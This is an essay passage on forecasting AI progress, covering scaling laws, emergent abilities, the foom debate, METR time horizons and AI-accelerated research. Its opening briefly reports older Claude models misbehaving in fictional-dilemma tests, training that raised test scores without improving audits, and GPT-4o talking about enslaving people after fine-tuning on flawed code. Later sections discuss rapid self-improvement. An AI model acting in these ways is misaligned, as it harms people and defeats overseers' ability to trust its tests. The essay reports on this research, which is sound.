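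Good behaviour can spread too, according to Anthropic's experiments with older versions of Claude, which Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* in May 2026. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a test built around fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from having to choose. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on situations that resembled the test reduced misconduct in the test too, but the model did no better in separate audits.

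Fine-tuning on a narrow fault made one model worse in general, but good behaviour does not reliably spread in this way. Jack Lindsey, in a December 2026 update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character frequently changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

People could foresee that a model might learn a different rule from the one intended. Anyone familiar with shortcuts could also have guessed that practising on cases like the test would improve the test score more than the conduct it was supposed to measure. But nobody could have calculated that training GPT-4o on flawed code would lead it to talk about enslaving people, or that practice at giving advice would improve Claude's own choices. In Saxe's network, one can predict what will be learned from the strengths of the patterns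 before training starts. Nobody knows how to calculate the relative strengths of "hostile" and "careless about security" for a language model, so developers have to train the model and then test it on things that seem unrelated to the training.

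## Can one predict how fast such systems will learn?

The manager of a project like Cyc can estimate its pace by multiplying the number of people writing rules by the number of rules each can write in a year. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years, and twice as many rules would have taken roughly twice as much work. A network's pace depends much less on how many people work on it than on how much data it trains on, how much computation its developers can pay for, and how good their methods are.

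Training computation has grown quickly, and methods have improved quickly too. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of two forecasters' old predictions, notes that the computation used in training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. If both trends hold for a year, computation grows by a factor of 4 and better methods make it about 2.8 times as effective, which together is equivalent to about 11 times the computation. To predict how fast a network will learn, one also needs to know how much the extra computation improves its performance.

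### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or computation grows. The best-known one for language models comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and published the results in 2022. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's loss on text it has not seen, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

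Doubling the model's size divides the term A/N^α by 2^0.34, or about 1.27, which cuts it by about 21%. Making the model ten times as large cuts it by about 54%. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage, because the other two terms don't change. The table starts from the team's own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Model | A/N^α | B/D^β | Total loss |
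|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Twice the size | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| Ten times the size | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |
| Ten times the size and ten times the data | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Training the model in the last row takes about 100 times as much computation, since the computation required is roughly proportional to N × D. The formula also helps developers decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times as large as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using a similar amount of computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla was indeed the better model.

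These predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the constants in the formula are less certain than they appear. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's published results in 2024, they got a similar α but quite different values for B, β and E. With their values, doubling Chinchilla's training data lowers the loss by about 0.017, instead of the original 0.029.

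Simon and colleagues point out that a scaling law applies within one family of architectures, and that nobody knows what determines its exponents. Most explanations attribute them to some structure in the data, such as a few skills coming up constantly and many coming up rarely. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. A scaling law therefore can't predict the effect of a method not yet invented. It also contains no dates, so a forecaster has to guess separately how much companies will spend and when.

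### From loss to skills

One can't tell from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.89 whether a model has learned to add. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google listed dozens of what they called emergent abilities, those absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The largest version of GPT-3, for example, solved about 80% of three-digit additions, while the small versions solved almost none. Anyone extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted that the large one would fail too.

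Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
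| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but its score stays close to zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match.

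This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A bank that wants a program to add up its accounts has no use for nearly correct totals, so for the bank the ability arrives late and quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to anticipate it by tracking the accuracy of each digit. That is easy for arithmetic, but for a task such as writing a proof, nobody knows what corresponds to the digits or how many of them have to be right.

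Later work supports parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some skills stay at the level of guessing until a model's loss falls below a threshold, even under smooth scoring. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same networks from different random starts and found that, for some tasks, a run tends either to learn the skill or to miss it. Larger networks are more likely to learn it, and that likelihood can rise smoothly with size even though a single series of models, each trained once, appears to jump. Also in 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reexamined published attempts to predict task scores from loss and found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases.

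A jump in a score is no longer good evidence that something sudden happened inside the network, but forecasts of when a particular skill will appear are still unreliable. The order in which skills appear is easier to predict, as it was in a 2026 study of when language models learn to pass 91 small tasks.

### Three days of self-play and centuries of Go

The largest and most debated jump came from AlphaGo Zero, which needed only three days of self-play to surpass the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this likely and expected it to take weeks or hours. Hanson expected many systems and companies to improve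 together, each depending on the others.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero had removed one of Hanson's main reasons for expecting slow progress. As he understood Hanson, the knowledge that people have accumulated in each field should prevent AI from gaining quickly in many fields at once. Go players had spent centuries working out openings and tactics, but AlphaGo Zero played better without this knowledge. It was also simpler than its predecessor, so DeepMind had not needed a large market of companies selling specialised parts. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any of them, without any program redesigning itself.

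He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he replied that people had the same rules and opportunity to practise, and it still took them centuries.

That reply works for Go because everything worth knowing about Go follows from its rules. Most knowledge isn't like that. For example, somebody had to observe patients to discover that primaquine is dangerous for some of them.

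Hanson replied that he had never denied that powerful, simple tools exist. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted statistical models far better than people, and AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. But most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the best evidence about broad systems would come from other broad systems, mainly the human brain, so one strong but narrow program could show very little about them. He added that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away.

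Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in discussions with Yudkowsky in 2021. He thought progress in Go looked smoother once one counted the earlier programs and how little effort had gone into them. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year since 1980, and one would expect a well-funded team to gain a lot in a field that few people had worked on.

His own figures supported this view less than he first thought. He initially put AlphaZero about five years ahead of the trend. He then noticed that it was rated about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for faster hardware and for self-play's tendency to exaggerate rating differences, he settled on about ten years ahead. This roughly matches the estimate of the experts who thought in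 2016 that grandmaster play was ten years away. They may have extended the earlier trend correctly and been wrong only because progress then sped up.

This does not undermine Christiano's more general argument that large jumps become rarer as a technology attracts more money, because many people are already trying every promising improvement. Go was neglected, while language models were becoming an industry, and he expected AI to develop as semiconductors and aeroplanes had. Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so far-sighted, and thought the decisive advance might come from an area nobody had paid much attention to.

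### How the old predictions have done

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate and gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc was a dead end. But he had expected algorithms to matter much more than computation, and once guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind as capable as a person's. Anyone who believed this would have been very surprised by the following decade. Hanson was also right, according to the review, that AI designs would become more alike and that improvements would spread between projects. Most systems now use transformers, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text.

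Some of the review's readers disagreed about sharing knowledge between models. They pointed out that one language model can train on another's outputs, but that developers have no good way to move knowledge directly from inside one model to another.

The review leaves open whether AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero counted as evidence for Yudkowsky, while GPT-4, which trained on a large share of everything people have written, counted as evidence for Hanson. The review also says, mistakenly, that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 needed human games to get started. The program learned from self-play, although people designed its rewards in some detail.

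The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in 2026 relied heavily on existing mathematics. Accumulated knowledge was therefore very useful as a starting point, as Hanson held, but it did not limit what the model could reach. His idea that breadth requires a great many separate tools has held up less well. Language models owe most of their range to one architecture and two stages of training, and an estimate of centuries now looks far too long. But no single system has left the rest behind. Competing laboratories have reached similar levels within months of each other, which is closer to what Hanson described than to foom.

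### How many examples does learning take?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so the program learned quickly in calendar time but used roughly 45 times as many games.

The gap is even larger for language. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is around 270,000 times as many words.

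This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Qwen3 learned 119 languages and a vast number of facts that no 13-year-old knows. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and evolution shaped their brains. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on one child's experience, using 61 hours of video from a camera on the child's head. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a network can learn some words from a realistic amount of data for a child, though its command of language is still far below a toddler's.

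Better methods can also reduce the data a network needs. DeepMind's first well-known Atari program, from 2015, practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. MuZero, which scored much higher, used about 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play. In 2021, EfficientZero needed only two hours of play per game. Its median score over 26 games was slightly above that of a human tester who had also practised for about two hours. It performed about as well as the 2015 program while using a five-hundredth of the data. However, these games don't require much exploring, and EfficientZero did far more computation for each frame.

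Yudkowsky saw EfficientZero as a sudden leap that should not happen on Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the data needed for a given score had been falling by a factor of two to four every year, so he considered another factor of about four fast but not shocking. Neither had precise figures, because researchers had mostly reported scores after a fixed amount of practice, not the amount of practice needed to reach a fixed score. Reporting results this way also makes many claims about data efficiency hard to check.

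Needing a lot of data is a serious handicap only when data is scarce. AlphaGo Zero could play about 19 games a second, with exact rules, a clear result and no harm done by a bad move. A company testing a new drug may wait years for one result, and it can't simulate the trial because nobody knows the rules of the human body well enough to write them down. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, since a computer can check a proof or test a program. AI has also advanced fastest in these fields recently, which suggests that how easily a system can get practice with checkable results is one of the better guides to where progress will be quick.

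A trained language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Its data efficiency therefore depends on whether one counts the trillions of tokens used to train it or only the examples for the new task.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures this second kind of learning. A system is given no instructions and faces small game-like environments it has not seen before. It has to experiment to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the system uses compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

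When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored less than 1%. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Nobody could have calculated this from the March scores. A score below 1% gives a forecaster almost no trend to extend because, as Schaeffer and colleagues explained, a model may improve a great deal while its score barely moves. Progress on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, would have been a better guide. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. A forecaster who assumed that models would master the new test in about the same time would have been too cautious,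 but much closer than one who thought the low scores showed a lasting barrier.

The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. Now that a system has reached 100%, the test can't measure further progress on that setup.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed a measure that doesn't stop at 100%. It sets models a large collection of tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

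chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls with length. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has a 50% chance at two-hour tasks, an 80% chance at half-hour tasks and a 20% chance at eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times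 come from people new to the project, who are slower than the staff who normally do such work.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

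The trend has therefore predicted the direction of progress well but its speed poorly. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Extending the seven-month trend from there gives about seven hours for November 2026, but the best public models have reached up to 27 hours, and on harder tasks. Even so, Greenblatt noted in 2025 that much larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. This is roughly the pattern Christiano expected from a crowded, well-funded field, except that the pace keeps increasing.

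*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is an unusually clear record of one forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40. In February, a new model already reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded that she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. As of November, her January forecast looks better than the correction, though the comparison isn't exact because METR changed its tasks in between. The February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was a reason not to revise the forecast so much because of one model.

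### How solid is the trend?

The measure becomes less reliable as models improve, because better models must be tested on longer tasks, which are expensive to create and time. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and this alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

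*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long as well, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift a predicted date by only about four months.

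A more basic problem is that equal steps on the scale may not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the usual assumption was fairly accurate, so the unevenness probably doesn't explain why growth has been so fast since models passed the 30-minute mark.

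Cotra points out that a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks, and that most software projects lasting several months may be similar. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to manage a project of any size by dividing it up, and a horizon of a thousand hours would mean little. She suspects this will work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

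The trend is also weak evidence about work that a computer can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has yet shown that this improvement follows the same curve.

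Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this complaint. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google have reported for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from comparing extrapolations with measurements, because he estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on other tests. But METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result, so a large gap is plausible. METR's graph alone is therefore not a reliable guide to when AI will be able to do a particular job.

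### When AI speeds up its own development

All these extrapolations assume that whatever has been driving progress will continue at a similar pace. This is doubtful if AI systems do more and more of the research, in which case Yudkowsky's original argument about self-improvement becomes relevant again.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not have surprised METR. Outsiders can't check the estimate very well. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

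Some forecasters revised their predictions within days of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the report, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Faster research need not lead to foom. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The total effort also includes computation for experiments, which AI researchers can't run without chips. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first step look much stronger than before. They also count against economists who expected a shortage of computation to keep research from even doubling in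 speed. But a shortage could still slow research later, and some improvements in method may appear only when companies train larger models. Progress would then again depend partly on how fast people can build chip factories and power stations.
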